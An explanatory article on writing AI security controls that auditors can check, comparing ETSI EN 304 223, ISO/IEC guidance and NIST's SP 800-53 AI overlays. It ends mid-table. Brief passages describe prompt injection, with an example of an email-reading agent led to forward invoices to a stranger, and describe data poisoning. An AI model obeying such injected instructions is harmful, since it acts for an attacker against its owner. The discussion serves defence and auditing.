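# How to write AI security controls that are specific enough to audit and general enough to reuse

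## What a security control is and what makes it auditable

A security control is a technical, physical or organisational measure that reduces a security risk. Examples include software that refuses a login without a second code, a locked server room, and a rule that two people must approve a large payment. Standards bodies, governments and industry groups collect controls in catalogues. Organisations adopt a catalogue, and auditors check whether the controls are in place and work. Customers, insurers and regulators rely on the auditors' findings because they can seldom check for themselves.

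All of this depends on how the authors of a catalogue word it. With loose wording, two auditors can examine the same company and reach opposite verdicts. Tight wording suits the kind of system the authors had in mind and misfires on others. AI makes the second problem acute, since one catalogue may have to serve an employer that ranks résumés with a small statistical model, a bank with a support chatbot, a software firm with a coding agent, and a developer of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. (An agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools, for instance by running code or sending email, where a plain chatbot only produces text.)

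### The parts of a control

People who work in security often use "control" for both a measure and the sentence in a standard that requires it. Calling the sentence a "requirement" helps, because a company can satisfy a requirement with a poor measure, or have a good measure that the requirement doesn't describe.

A control objective is the result the drafters want, whatever the means. For a control on departing staff, the objective is that nobody who has left the company can still get into the systems on which it trains and runs its models. The scope rule sets which systems the control covers, perhaps every system that holds training data or a model, but not the page for booking meeting rooms. The requirement might read, "The organisation disables the accounts of departing staff within ... hours." The blank is a parameter, a value that someone fills in for each organisation or system. A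 bank may write 4 and a small charity 72. The assessment procedure lists the auditor's steps. Here the auditor gets the names of leavers from payroll, picks 25 of them, and compares each person's last working day with the time their account was disabled. The evidence is what the auditor bases the verdict on, in this case the payroll list, the account records and probably an interview with whoever handles departures.

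A drafter can put the precision in any of these places. A broad requirement with an exact assessment procedure may be just as easy to check as an exact requirement with no procedure, and it gives the company more freedom in how it complies. Catalogues for AI differ a good deal in where they put the precision. The European standard EN 304 223, for example, keeps its provisions broad.

Auditors judge a control's design separately from its operation. Design effectiveness is whether the control would meet its objective if everyone followed it exactly. Suppose a company disables an account whenever the personnel department sends a departure notice, but the department sends no notices for contractors because an agency employs them. Staff act on every notice within the hour, yet former contractors can still log in, so the fault lies in the design. Operating effectiveness is whether the control worked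 in practice over the audit period, often several months or a year. Suppose the company fixes the design by sending notices for contractors too. The control still fails in operation if four accounts in the auditors' sample of 25 leavers stayed open for three weeks in August while the one person who closes accounts was on holiday.

An auditor can assess a control's design in a day or two from documents and a demonstration. Assessing its operation requires records from the whole audit period, so a company that kept none cannot show that the control worked, even if its staff were careful.

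### What ISO and IEC ask of drafters

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish general guidance on writing requirements that somebody will later check. The second edition is ISO/IEC 17007, *Conformity assessment* (2026), and its intended readers include standards developers, regulators, industry associations and the owners of certification schemes. "Conformity assessment" means demonstrating that something fulfils stated requirements, and it includes testing, inspection, auditing and certification.

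ISO/IEC distinguish requirements for the thing under assessment, methods for a single assessment activity such as a test, and rules for a whole scheme, including rules for the bodies that do the assessing. Their first principle is to keep these three kinds of provision separate. In the leaver example, the sentence about disabling accounts is a requirement and the sampling of 25 names is a method. The first edition, ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2009), said that such a separation lets organisations use the requirements without seeking a certificate and makes it easier for regulators to refer to them. But it did let drafters put sampling and test methods next to the characteristic they measure.

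Both editions then give four more principles, though ISO and IEC updated all five for 2026. Drafters should stay neutral about who does the assessing, so that a supplier, a customer or an independent body could do it. They should treat assessment as a series of functions, which the 2009 edition listed as selection, determination, review and attestation, and surveillance where needed. They should follow established good practice. Finally, they should make results comparable, which matters most for auditability. In the 2009 wording, drafters must write "with sufficient detail to ensure that conformity assessment results will be comparable and reproducible". Drafters can test any requirement by asking whether two competent auditors, working separately, would reach the same verdict.

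ISO's *Conformity assessment for standards writers* (2016), a booklet summarising the 2009 edition, turns the principle into drafting advice. Requirements should allow only one interpretation. Where possible they should state results, with limiting values and tolerances, and they may set out several classes or grades. A test method should cover how to choose samples, what data to record, the acceptance limits and the tolerable uncertainty. However, a requirement can be detailed or general, according to a note under the term's definition in the 2025 final draft of ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment*.

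A drafter also has to decide what the auditor will assess. ISO and IEC's list of possibilities includes products, data, persons, organisations and management systems. This choice matters for AI because a certificate for how a company manages security gives customers rather little information about the chatbot on its website. It is also unclear whether older assessment procedures work for AI. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026), writing from inside the German accreditation body, argue in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* that the European Union law's reliance on procedures from other product laws leads to a risk classification that neglects risks specific to AI. They also question whether several of those procedures suit AI systems.

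### Prescribing the means, the result or a process

The advice to write in terms of results is one position in an older debate about regulation. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) sorts regulations by the stage of a company's work at which they intervene. Technology-based regulation prescribes the means, such as a particular filter on a chimney. Performance-based regulation prescribes the result, such as a limit on what leaves the chimney. Management-based regulation prescribes a process in which the company must analyse its own hazards and draw up a plan against them.

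Food safety was one of their cases of the last kind. Under rules that the US Department of Agriculture issued in 1996, each meat or poultry plant has to go through its production stage by stage and identify the points at which it can remove or reduce a hazard. For each point, the plant sets a limit, decides how often to check it, and plans what to do when a check fails. It also keeps extensive records. The regulations give examples of hazards and responses without requiring any particular one. Inspectors can read the plan and the records, and can take their own samples. The same regulation can therefore apply to different plants and still be exact in each one, because an inspector can hold a plant to the temperature it wrote down. A plant might choose a lenient limit, but the rules partly guard against this by also prohibiting it from shipping contaminated food, whatever its plan allowed.

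A requirement to plan can be much weaker than this. Massachusetts required heavy users of toxic chemicals to write plans for using less, and a state-authorised planner had to certify each plan, but the law did not require firms to carry out their plans. An auditor under such a law can establish only that a document exists and has the right contents.

Coglianese and Lazer argue that what a regulator should prescribe depends largely on two conditions. If companies resemble one another and their technology is stable, the regulator can prescribe the means without doing much harm. If the regulator can measure results cheaply, directly or through a close proxy, it can prescribe results and let each company find its own cheapest way to achieve them. If neither condition holds, the theoretical case for prescribing a process is strong, because the companies know far more about their own hazards than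 the regulator does.

Coglianese and Lazer wrote about government regulators and did not include AI among their cases, but AI security seems to fall largely into that last, difficult category. The systems differ widely and change fast. The result that matters is the absence of successful attacks, which is hard to measure because a year with no detected attacks may mean that the defences worked, that nobody attacked, or that a theft went unnoticed. Their caveat that prescribing a process has only potential benefits also applies to AI security. A company may plan without being committed to the public goal, and it is often unclear what good management consists of, which is the main problem for an auditor.

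Still, a drafter can choose differently for different parts of a catalogue. Much of an AI system is ordinary computing, with accounts, networks and storage that are similar across companies, and prescribing the means works fairly well for those parts. Drafters can also use proxies for outcomes that are hard to measure directly. Coglianese and Lazer count a regulator as able to measure a plant's carbon dioxide emissions if it can calculate them from the plant's inputs, without a detector on the chimney. A security drafter can look for similar proxies, such as the time a company needs to trace an incident.

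### When detail pays for itself

How much to settle in advance is a separate question, which Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, treats as one of economic cost. A rule in his sense gets its content before people act ("drive at no more than 50"), while a standard gets its content afterwards, when a judge applies it to what somebody did ("drive at a safe speed"). This legal sense of "standard" is different from published standards such as ISO/IEC 17007. Rules cost more to write because somebody has to work out the right answer beforehand, but standards cost more to apply because everyone who has to comply, and everyone who judges them, must work it out.

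Frequency therefore decides a good deal. Let W be the cost of writing a requirement and A the cost of applying it once. The rule is cheaper overall when the number of applications exceeds

(W for the rule − W for the standard) ÷ (A for the standard − A for the rule).

Suppose a precise logging rule takes 400 hours of expert time to write and a vague one takes 40, but each audit takes 2 hours under the precise rule and 8 under the vague one. The precise rule takes 360 more hours to write and saves 6 hours per audit, so it makes up the difference after 60 audits. These figures are invented, but any catalogue in wide use passes such a threshold quickly if the audited cases are similar. If they are not, the rule gives wrong answers for some of them or needs exceptions, which take more time to write. Precise rules are also less worthwhile when requirements change quickly. If a requirement must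 be rewritten every year, each version has only one year of audits in which to make up the extra writing time.

Kaplow also distinguishes when a law's content is decided from how detailed it is. A rule can be simple or detailed, and so can a judge's reasoning under a standard. The complaint that rules catch harmless cases and miss harmful ones is often about simple rules, not rules in general. In a control catalogue, a scope rule that treats agents and résumé screeners differently is more detailed but still settles the answer in advance.

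### One control in three wordings

Logging shows what these choices do in practice. The objective is that after an incident the company can find out what its AI system did. A first wording might be:

*The organisation keeps logs.*

An auditor checking a control that only requires logging would ask to see some logs, and almost any company has some. One auditor might accept the web server's record of who connected and when. Another might fail the same company for not logging prompts, the text that users and programs send to the model. Both interpretations are consistent with the control. Its wording appears to fit every system because it requires so little. It is least useful for agents, since a record that an agent was running on Tuesday afternoon doesn't show which files it deleted.

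A second wording prescribes the means:

*The organisation keeps every prompt, output and tool call for 90 days.*

A tool call is an agent's instruction to run another program. The auditor would now ask for the logging configuration and the retention setting, look up entries from 89 days ago, and compare the number of requests on the model supplier's bill with the number in the log. Two auditors would mostly agree, but they might disagree on marginal questions, such as whether a document that the system fetched and added to the user's question counts as part of the prompt.

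The requirement works poorly in several cases. A résumé screener that takes in a file and returns a score has no prompts or tool calls in the usual sense. A chatbot that discusses people's debts or illnesses would accumulate three months of intimate text, which is itself worth stealing. A company that discovers a compromised agent after five months will find the relevant entries gone. Even a complete log can lack the detail an investigator needs. In *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, a white paper from the Sapienza University of Rome, Bisconti and Galisai (2026) propose that standards define which fields a log must contain, including the model's identity and version, the data sources it drew on, and the parameters and outputs of any tools. They also call for synchronised clocks and protection against tampering. Each addition makes the log more useful but also narrows the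 range of systems the requirement fits.

The third wording prescribes a result:

*The organisation can reconstruct any tool call of the last 90 days within one working day.*

Here the auditor would pick some tool calls and time how long the company takes to produce the answer for each. It is better to pick them from the systems that received the calls, such as the payment system or the code repository, because a sample drawn from the log cannot include calls the log missed. The company may store whatever data it likes, in any form, as long as it can produce the answer.

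Two auditors may disagree about whether a company meets this requirement because the sentence doesn't define "reconstruct" or set a sample size. The definition might cover who or what started the task, which model version ran, what text it was given, what instructions it sent to the tool and what the tool returned. Sample size matters because an auditor who tests only a few calls can easily miss failures. If the company cannot reconstruct 5% of its tool calls, an auditor who tests 5 calls has a 77% chance of finding nothing wrong (0.95 to the fifth power), while one who tests 50 has only about an 8% chance. The two will usually reach different verdicts unless the assessment procedure specifies the sample size.

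This wording fits agents well. A résumé screener or a chatbot without tools passes automatically because it has no tool calls to reconstruct, even though a rejected applicant may want to know how the screener arrived at a score. A scope rule would solve this by confining the sentence to agents, with a companion sentence about decisions or answers for other systems. The time limits would also need to vary. Bisconti and Galisai observe that logging adequate for a retail chatbot would not be adequate for a forensic audit in law enforcement. They propose a standard for all AI that sets the methods and the form of the evidence, and a profile for each sector that sets the thresholds. They report no trial of this approach, but the food-safety rules have the same structure, with the exact figures added at a lower level.

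A drafter could also prescribe a process by requiring the company to use a risk assessment to decide what to log and how long to keep the logs. Two auditors would then agree that the assessment exists but might well disagree about whether it is good.

### What AI changes

AI adds difficulties that a payroll system doesn't have, and the first is that outputs vary. Bisconti and Galisai note that the same model, given the same input and nominally the same configuration, can give different answers on different runs. An investigator therefore cannot reconstruct a tool call simply by running the prompt again. Engineers can suppress the variation by fixing random seeds, hardware and software versions, but the test then often no longer resembles the system in use. Bisconti and Galisai want standards to define reproducibility as the stability of measured properties under controlled variation, with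 confidence intervals, instead of as identical outputs.

For security, the property is often the attack success rate, the share of attempted attacks that achieve their goal in a test. Some certification schemes, such as AIUC-1, use attack tests as audit evidence. An auditor who sees no success in 100 independent attempts can conclude, with 95% confidence, only that the true rate is below about 3%. At a rate of 3%, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. So a requirement that the system "resists" an attack means little until someone sets the number of attempts and the highest success rate that passes.

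Models also change through updates and retraining on new data. An auditor of ordinary software can infer a good deal from settings that stayed the same all year, but a model can behave differently after an update even when every setting around it is unchanged, so a test in March is weak evidence of operating effectiveness in October. Bisconti and Galisai propose that standards specify what a company monitors continuously, what it tests at intervals and which changes require a formal reassessment, partly because repeating the full evaluation every time could cost too much.

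The company that deploys a model often doesn't own it, either. The bank with the chatbot probably rents access to a model that another company trained and runs. It never holds the model weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves. Anyone who copies the weights has in effect copied the model, so a requirement to protect them makes sense for the developer or the host, but the bank has no weights to protect. Data poisoning, in which an attacker plants material in the training data to make the model learn certain behaviour, raises the same issue. A customer who cannot see the data has little chance of finding the planted material, and even developers rely on data that others collected. Bisconti and Galisai argue that a standard demanding total control over all data would block legitimate development, while one that ignored data would fail to secure trustworthy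 behaviour. They would scale the required control and evidence to the risk. A drafter must in any case specify which company has to do what, and what evidence a customer may accept from a supplier.

Some attacks have no complete fix. Prompt injection is text in a model's input that makes it follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of the user or the operator. For example, an agent that reads its owner's email may obey a message telling it to forward the last ten invoices to a stranger. The owner's instructions and the stranger's message reach the model as one stream of text, and nobody has found a way to make a model keep them apart every time. If a requirement reads "the system prevents prompt injection", a strict auditor has to fail every company, while a lenient one will pass any company that has bought a filter. Drafters can instead set a maximum attack success rate. Or they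 can accept that an attacker will sometimes take control of the agent, and limit which files it can open, whom it can email, and how much it can spend before a person has to approve. An auditor can check those limits in the permission settings, regardless of what the model does on a given run.

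## Broad provisions in the European standard EN 304 223

EN 304 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), is a European standard published by ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute. ETSI adopted it on 8 December 2025, and national standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to endorse it and withdraw any conflicting standards. The requirements fill only six of its 16 pages. Its definition of an AI system is broad enough to cover a résumé screener, a support chatbot, a coding agent and a frontier model. The main exclusion is systems that academics build purely for research and will not deploy.

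EN 304 223 began as a voluntary British code. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology announced in its *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* that it would submit the code to ETSI as the basis for a global standard. Organisations that answered the department's consultation had asked for more guidance on implementing the code, so the department commissioned an implementation guide, which also went to ETSI. ETSI published a first version as a technical specification, TS 104 223, in April 2025 and then turned it into the European standard. In January 2026 Wired-Gov reported that the UK would soon update its own code to match.

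### Thirteen principles and 72 provisions

The standard has 13 principles in five phases: secure design, development, deployment, maintenance and end of life. The principles contain 72 numbered provisions. Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Unveils New Baseline Requirements for Securing AI* gives the same number for the 2025 specification. Of these provisions, 49 contain at least one "shall", which marks a requirement in standards language, and 23 contain only "should", which marks a recommendation.

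Most provisions for design (18 of 26) and development (22 of 31) are mandatory, but only 3 of the 8 for maintenance are. For example, a company must log what its system and users do, but ETSI only recommends analysing those logs for attacks, so a company that never looks at its logs can still conform. A company must also test a model before release, but the standard only recommends treating a major update as a new version that needs new security tests. This is a weak point, given how much an update can change a model.

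Most provisions name the role that has to act. Developers create or adapt a model or system, System Operators deploy and maintain it, and Data Custodians control who may use the data and keep it intact. For instance, Developers must provide security patches where possible, and System Operators must pass them on to users. One organisation can hold several roles. A bank that rents a model for its support chatbot is a System Operator, and the model's supplier is a Developer. If the bank fine-tunes the model on its own data, it becomes a Developer too, because it has adapted the model. Unlike the AI Controls Matrix, a catalogue from the Cloud Security Alliance, EN 304 223 does not give audit steps for each role.

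### What an auditor can check

The 49 mandatory provisions fall roughly into three groups, based on what an auditor has to decide. Each provision counts once, and any recommendations or examples inside it are ignored. A provision with several duties goes in the group of the duty that is hardest to check. Words that only describe how an act is done, such as "regularly" or "accessible", do not affect a provision's group.

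| What the auditor decides | Number | Provisions |
|---|---|---|
| Whether something exists or happened | 24 | 5.1.1-1, 5.1.1-2, 5.1.1-2.2, 5.1.2-1.1, 5.1.2-3, 5.1.3-2, 5.2.1-1, 5.2.2-4, 5.2.2-5, 5.2.3-2.2, 5.2.3-3, 5.2.3-4, 5.2.4-1, 5.2.4-1.2, 5.2.4-2, 5.2.5-1, 5.2.5-2, 5.3.1-1, 5.3.1-2, 5.3.1-2.1, 5.3.1-2.2, 5.4.2-1, 5.5.1-1, 5.5.1-2 |
| Whether a judgement fits the organisation's situation | 15 | 5.1.1-1.1, 5.1.2-1, 5.1.2-4, 5.1.2-5, 5.1.2-6, 5.1.2-7, 5.1.3-1, 5.1.3-1.1, 5.1.3-1.2, 5.1.3-1.3, 5.2.1-3, 5.2.2-1, 5.2.2-3, 5.2.3-2, 5.4.1-1 |
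| Whether protection is sufficient, with no level stated | 10 | 5.1.2-2, 5.1.4-3, 5.2.1-2, 5.2.1-4, 5.2.1-4.1, 5.2.1-4.2, 5.2.2-2, 5.2.3-1, 5.2.3-2.1, 5.4.1-1.1 |

Some of these placements are debatable, and the rule is lenient. About half of the 24 provisions in the top row contain a word describing how something must be done that two auditors could read differently, such as "accessible", which appears in six.

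Provision 5.2.4-1.2 is among the easiest to check. ETSI requires Developers to release cryptographic hashes for the model components they make available to others. A hash is a short string that software computes from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. The auditor downloads the component, computes its hash and compares it with the published one, so two auditors would almost always agree. However, a match shows only that the file is the one the developer released, and the developer may have trained the model on poisoned data. The provision also doesn't specify a hashing method, so a developer could use an obsolete one that attackers can defeat.

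Many checks that something exists are easy to pass because, like a bare requirement to keep logs, they don't specify what is adequate. Provision 5.4.2-1 requires logs that support incident investigations, but it doesn't specify which fields to record or how long to keep the logs. Provision 5.2.5-1 requires security testing before release without specifying how much testing is enough or what results are acceptable.

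Under provision 5.1.2-6, an AI system's permissions on other systems must be "only provided as required for functionality" and someone must assess their risk. Deciding which permissions are required takes judgement. An auditor can compare the list of permissions with a description of what the system is for. An agent that summarises incoming mail, for example, needs to read messages but not delete them. However, the company writes the description. If it says the agent manages the mailbox, permission to delete becomes necessary and the same settings would pass the audit. The auditor can still check that the permissions match the description the company wrote.

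Provision 5.1.2-2 is even harder to audit. Developers and System Operators must ensure that their systems can "withstand adversarial AI attacks, unexpected inputs and AI system failure". As with a requirement to prevent prompt injection, a strict auditor would fail every system that takes in untrusted text, while a lenient one would pass any system with an input filter. Neither would contradict the provision, because it doesn't specify the attacks, the number of attempts or the acceptable success rate.

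### "Proportionate" and similar words

Where training data or model weights could be confidential, provision 5.2.1-4.2 requires Developers to "put proportionate protections in place". ETSI does not say what the protections should be proportionate to. It could be the value of the weights, the likelihood of theft or what the company can afford. For example, a start-up that spent €5 million training a model and has €50,000 a year for security may need strong protections given the value of the weights, but only modest ones given its budget.

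Several other provisions at least specify what an auditor should compare. The use of a system must be appropriate "to the sensitivity of the data it was trained on", and its permissions must match its functionality. Provision 5.1.3-1.3 gives only a weak reference point, because System Operators choose controls for the risks they have found partly by cost and in line with their own risk tolerance. Two banks with the same chatbot and the same weakness could both conform, one by fixing the weakness and the other by recording that it tolerates the risk. The auditor can check whether each bank followed its policy, but the standard gives no basis for rejecting the policy.

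Some qualifying phrases make a provision more precise by defining when it applies. The duty to defend an API, the interface through which other software calls a model, applies only if a Developer offers one to outsiders. The permissions provision applies only where the system interacts with other systems or data sources, so it doesn't cover a simple chatbot without such connections. But a condition can also let companies avoid a duty. Provision 5.1.4-3 requires technical measures to support human oversight "where human oversight is a risk control", but the standard only recommends designing systems for human oversight. A company that never lists oversight as a control therefore doesn't have to provide any evidence under that provision.

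"Proportionate" is useful because it lets one sentence apply to a small firm with a résumé screener and to a frontier developer, when the same list of measures would be excessive for one or inadequate for the other. An assessment procedure could make the requirement easier to audit without adding a number to the standard. It could require the company to record what it is protecting, against whom, and why it rejected stronger measures. An auditor could then compare the record with the facts and with the measures in place. That would expose careless reasoning but would not set a minimum, which is why other schemes, such as the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, describe the attacker that the protections have to stop.

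### Examples and assessment in separate documents

ETSI planned to put the detail in other documents. Its *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (TR 104 128, 2025) gives examples of how to meet each of the 72 provisions. The examples take up 54 pages, about nine times the length of the provisions. Because the guide is a technical report, it contains no "shall", so a company can ignore every example and still conform to the standard. Another document, TS 104 216, is meant to cover how to assess conformity.

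This division follows ISO and IEC's principle of keeping requirements separate from methods of assessment. It also lets ETSI add examples about new kinds of attack to the guide without reopening the standard, which is slow to change. Nearly 18 months passed between ETSI's first specification and the deadline for national adoption, a step the guide doesn't need.

The assessment document matters more to auditors than the guide, and it is the least certain part of the scheme. EN 304 223 refers to it as if it were available, but Wired-Gov reported in January 2026 that it was still in development. It is unconfirmed whether the document has been published since then, or how it would help auditors reach a verdict on a vague provision. An assessment method for "withstand adversarial AI attacks" would have to specify which attacks to try, what the tester may know about the system, how many attempts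 to make and how many may succeed. The limits would probably need to be stricter for an agent that can move money than for a chatbot that only answers questions.

Publication would not fully solve the problem either, because ETSI lists both companion documents as informative references, so conformity doesn't depend on them. An auditor could use a different method and still issue a verdict under EN 304 223. Verdicts would become comparable only if customers, regulators or a certification scheme required auditors to use the same method.

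### Measuring conformity continuously

ETSI's *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (2026), or TS 104 008, describes a general method for turning broad requirements into measurements, so that software can do much of the auditing while a system is in use. It covers requirements from any source but does not cite EN 304 223, so a company that wants to combine the two has to work out the connection itself.

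The process starts with scoping, in which the company gathers the laws, standards and policies that apply to one AI system and merges them into a single list of requirements. Where they conflict, law takes precedence over standards, and standards over industry practice and company policy. ETSI illustrates this with a fictional firm whose AI assistant summarises customer-support tickets and drafts replies. The firm must keep readable personal data out of the assistant's outputs and logs.

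The company then makes the requirement measurable, a step that ETSI calls operationalisation. It decides which qualities are at stake (here privacy and accountability), identifies the risks, and chooses a metric, a limit, a method and a frequency. In the example, the company measures the share of outputs and log entries in which a scanner detects personal data, and sets the limit at 0.5%. The scanner uses a model to find names and pattern matching to find email addresses and phone numbers. It runs weekly and whenever the company deploys a new version, and the company keeps the results for 180 days. All of this goes into a machine-readable file, which is used to configure the measuring software after stakeholders review and approve it.

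From then on, software does most of the work, collecting the evidence, calculating the metric, comparing it with the limit and producing a report. In the example report the rate is 0.3%, so the assistant counts as conformant. A rate above the limit would change that status and call for corrective action, and the next measurements would show whether it had worked. The company can review the reports itself or give an outside auditor access. ETSI also describes a "living certificate", which a certification body's software could renew or revoke as new data arrives.

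The method produces exact verdicts, but the company under audit chooses the metric and the limit. ETSI requires the company to justify the limit by the system's intended use and context, and an outside auditor, where there is one, must verify or formally accept the choice. In the example, the requirement is that no readable personal data appears, yet a limit of 0.5% allows 500 leaks in 100,000 outputs. ETSI explains that scanners raise false alarms, which makes a limit of zero impractical. But scanners also miss leaks. If the scanner in the example catches 60% of leaks and raises no false alarms, a measured rate of 0.3% means a true rate of 0.5%.

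A small sample can also let a failing assistant pass. Suppose the firm scans 200 outputs a week, and the scanner would detect personal data in 1% of all outputs, twice the limit. In about 40% of weeks, the sample would contain no more than one such output and the assistant would pass. Its chance of passing four weeks in a row is less than 3%, so continuous measurement is more likely to catch the problem than a single test each year.

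ETSI's second example concerns drift, a change in the incoming data that makes a model less reliable. A fictional retailer's forecasting model has a limit of 0.20 on the population stability index, a common measure of how far live data has moved from the training data. The index is 0.27 in the example, and the company has eight days to retrain the model and correct its data processing. For each range of values, the index multiplies the change in share by the natural logarithm of the new share divided by the old one, and adds the results. It would be about 0.27 if small and large orders each made up half of the training data but were now 25% and 75% of sales.

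A company could measure some provisions of EN 304 223 in this way. Software can check every release for a matching hash and a test record, and compare an agent's log with the records of the systems the agent acted on. It can also count the permissions an agent hasn't used for 90 days. This is a fair proxy for permissions the agent doesn't need, though it may need some of them for rare, legitimate tasks. The company can measure resistance to attack by running a set of attacks at each deployment, but a fixed set becomes less informative as attackers invent new methods and developers train against the old ones. Drift and anomalies suit continuous measurement best, but the provisions on them are only recommendations. A person still has to read the documents to check provisions that depend on reasons, such as whether the use of a system suits the sensitivity of its training data.

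There is little evidence yet of how well the method works. Knoblauch and Shrestha (2025) built a proof of concept on a system that answers questions about medical images, but applied only part of the guidelines they had chosen. Such a trial can show that the measurements are feasible, but not whether two companies with similar systems would choose comparable limits.

### Is a broad baseline worth having?

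ETSI presents EN 304 223 as a consistent baseline for the whole AI supply chain that gives developers, regulators and businesses clarity. A shared vocabulary has some value even when the requirements are loose, because a hospital and a bank that buy from the same supplier can ask for the same documents, which the supplier can prepare once. For companies that have done nothing about AI security, an inventory, an incident plan and a vulnerability disclosure policy are useful first steps, and an auditor can check whether they exist.

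Broad wording also goes out of date more slowly. EN 304 223 doesn't mention agents, but its provision on permissions applies to them unchanged. A list of approved filters or a maximum number of prompts per minute might have been out of date before every national body had adopted the standard. As Kaplow argues, detail is less worth the effort of writing when it needs frequent rewriting.

A customer may learn very little from a claim of conformity with EN 304 223. A company could meet the 24 provisions about existence with thin documents, satisfy most of the next 15 by recording generous judgements, and find a lenient auditor for the remaining 10. Coglianese and Lazer described a similar weakness in the Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals, which required firms to write plans but not to carry them out. EN 304 223 is stricter, because many of its provisions require action as well as documents,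 but conformity alone doesn't show whether a chatbot is well defended. A customer who needs to know has to ask what the auditor tested and what the results were.

### The AI Act's own cybersecurity standard

EN 304 223 is separate from the standard that the EU is preparing for its AI Act. Article 15(5) of the Act sets the cybersecurity requirements for high-risk AI systems, a legal category that includes software for ranking job applicants. The European Commission asked two other standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for standards to support the Act. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), numbered prEN 18282, is their draft cybersecurity standard. The entry for EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), the Estonian edition of ETSI's standard, lists no EU directive or regulation. Conformity with EN 304 223 may help a company prepare for the AI Act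 but creates no legal presumption that the company meets Article 15(5).

The draft doesn't create that presumption yet either. CEN and CENELEC submitted it to their members for comment in May 2026, and the German public comment period ended on 15 July, according to the German listing, DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). No later stage is confirmed. Even after adoption, the Commission would have to publish a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal before companies could rely on it for a presumption of conformity.

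EN 304 223 is organised by the stages of a system's life and includes ordinary security measures such as staff training and access control. CEN-CENELEC leave conventional security to other standards and organise their draft's measures largely by attack. For example, the draft has separate clauses on how to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control data poisoning. It also has clauses on the design of adversarial tests, what the tester should assume the attacker knows, and acceptance criteria. An auditor needs these to judge whether a system can withstand attacks. However, the clause on acceptance criteria is less than a page long, so it probably doesn't set separate limits for each kind of system.

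If a technique is not reasonably attainable for a particular system, the draft also lets the provider use an alternative measure and justify it in the technical documentation. This keeps the standard usable for systems on which a given defence doesn't work, but the auditor must then decide whether the technique was reasonably attainable and whether the alternative is good enough.

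## Adjustable parameters in NIST's control overlays for AI

ETSI makes one text fit many systems by keeping it broad, whereas the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) leaves blanks in its requirements for others to fill in. NIST's catalogue, SP 800-53, has roughly a thousand controls for computer systems of all kinds. According to Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security*, federal agencies must use it, and so must contractors under federal procurement rules and FedRAMP, the government's approval scheme for cloud services. NIST is now adapting the catalogue to AI.

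### How SP 800-53 adapts to different systems

An agency first rates the potential harm from a security failure in a system as low, moderate or high. A companion document, SP 800-53B, gives a starting set of controls, called a baseline, for each rating. A website with canteen menus might get the low baseline, and a system whose failure could endanger lives would get the high one.

Some controls have enhancements, which add a stricter or more specific requirement. For example, SC-07 covers the boundary between a system and outside networks, and its enhancement SC-07(10) covers exfiltration, in which an attacker gets information out across that boundary.

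NIST calls the blanks in its controls organisation-defined parameters. An organisation can either write in its own value or choose one from a list in the control. For example, RA-05 requires vulnerability scans, in which software looks for known flaws, but leaves the frequency blank. In Kaplow's terms, filling in the blank turns a standard into a rule, provided someone does it before the audit period starts.

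An overlay adjusts the catalogue for a whole class of systems, so each organisation doesn't have to do all of this work alone. Any interested group can write one. *Learn about the New NIST SP 800-53 Control Overlays* (Pillitteri and Vassilev, 2025) explains that an overlay can add controls to a baseline, modify or remove existing ones, and set parameter values.

For auditors, SP 800-53A breaks each requirement into determination statements, which the auditor marks true or false after examining documents and settings, interviewing staff and testing the system. Each parameter gets its own statement. NIST's assessment guide for SP 800-171, a related set of requirements for contractors, works the same way. myctrl.tools' *Vulnerability Monitoring and Scanning* reproduces that guide's statement on scanning: "the frequency at which the system is scanned for vulnerabilities is defined." The auditor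 then checks separately whether the scans happen that often. A company that wrote "every three years" would pass the first check, because it requires only that a value be defined, not that the value be sensible.

### The overlay project

NIST proposed the AI overlays in August 2025. One reason, according to Pillitteri and Vassilev, was that AI security guidelines are often very high-level, and organisations need guidelines "that can be consistently assessed". They chose SP 800-53 because AI systems mostly need the same controls as other software and many organisations already use the catalogue. Auditors could also reuse the procedures in SP 800-53A.

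NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* describes five uses of AI. NIST (2026) later divided them among four planned overlays in an annotated outline. IR 8605A is for predictive AI, which classifies or forecasts, and IR 8605B is for generative AI such as chatbots. IR 8605C is for developers, and IR 8605D combines the use cases for single agents and groups of agents. A separate report, IR 8605, will explain the method.

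The project is behind schedule. NIST first hoped to publish a draft for comment early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. Its January outline moved the target for the first two reports to the third quarter, which ended in June. As of 20 October 2026, the project page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still listed the outline as the latest document, so NIST appears not to have published a draft. It plans to finish the series in 2027 if it has the resources. SP 800-239, its 2026 draft on the security of AI data centres, is part of a different project.

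In October 2026, NIST renamed the project from COSAiS (Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems) to COSIS, and the page's title reflects the change. The renaming followed an executive order of 29 September that told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". Earlier documents keep the old name. The abbreviation "SI" is unfortunate because this catalogue already uses it for the system and information integrity controls.

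NIST assumes that an organisation using the overlays has rated its AI system as moderate and already implemented the full moderate baseline. This keeps each overlay short, since it can leave out most ordinary security controls. But a small private employer that uses AI to screen résumés may never have used SP 800-53, so the assumption probably doesn't hold there, and the moderate baseline may be too weak for a frontier developer. Use of the overlays is voluntary, and NIST has asked reviewers for alternatives to the assumption and intends to revisit it.

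### What NIST adds to 11 sample controls

The January outline has 11 sample controls for predictive AI and names another 48 as candidates. For each sample, NIST lists the phases of the system's life in which the control applies and the relevant attacks. The format allows NIST to rewrite the requirement, recommend a parameter value, or change the discussion (the explanatory text that accompanies a control). In the samples, NIST writes new discussion text for all 11 controls and recommends one parameter value, in RA-05, but rewrites no requirements.

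| Control | In the moderate baseline? | Main subject of the new discussion text |
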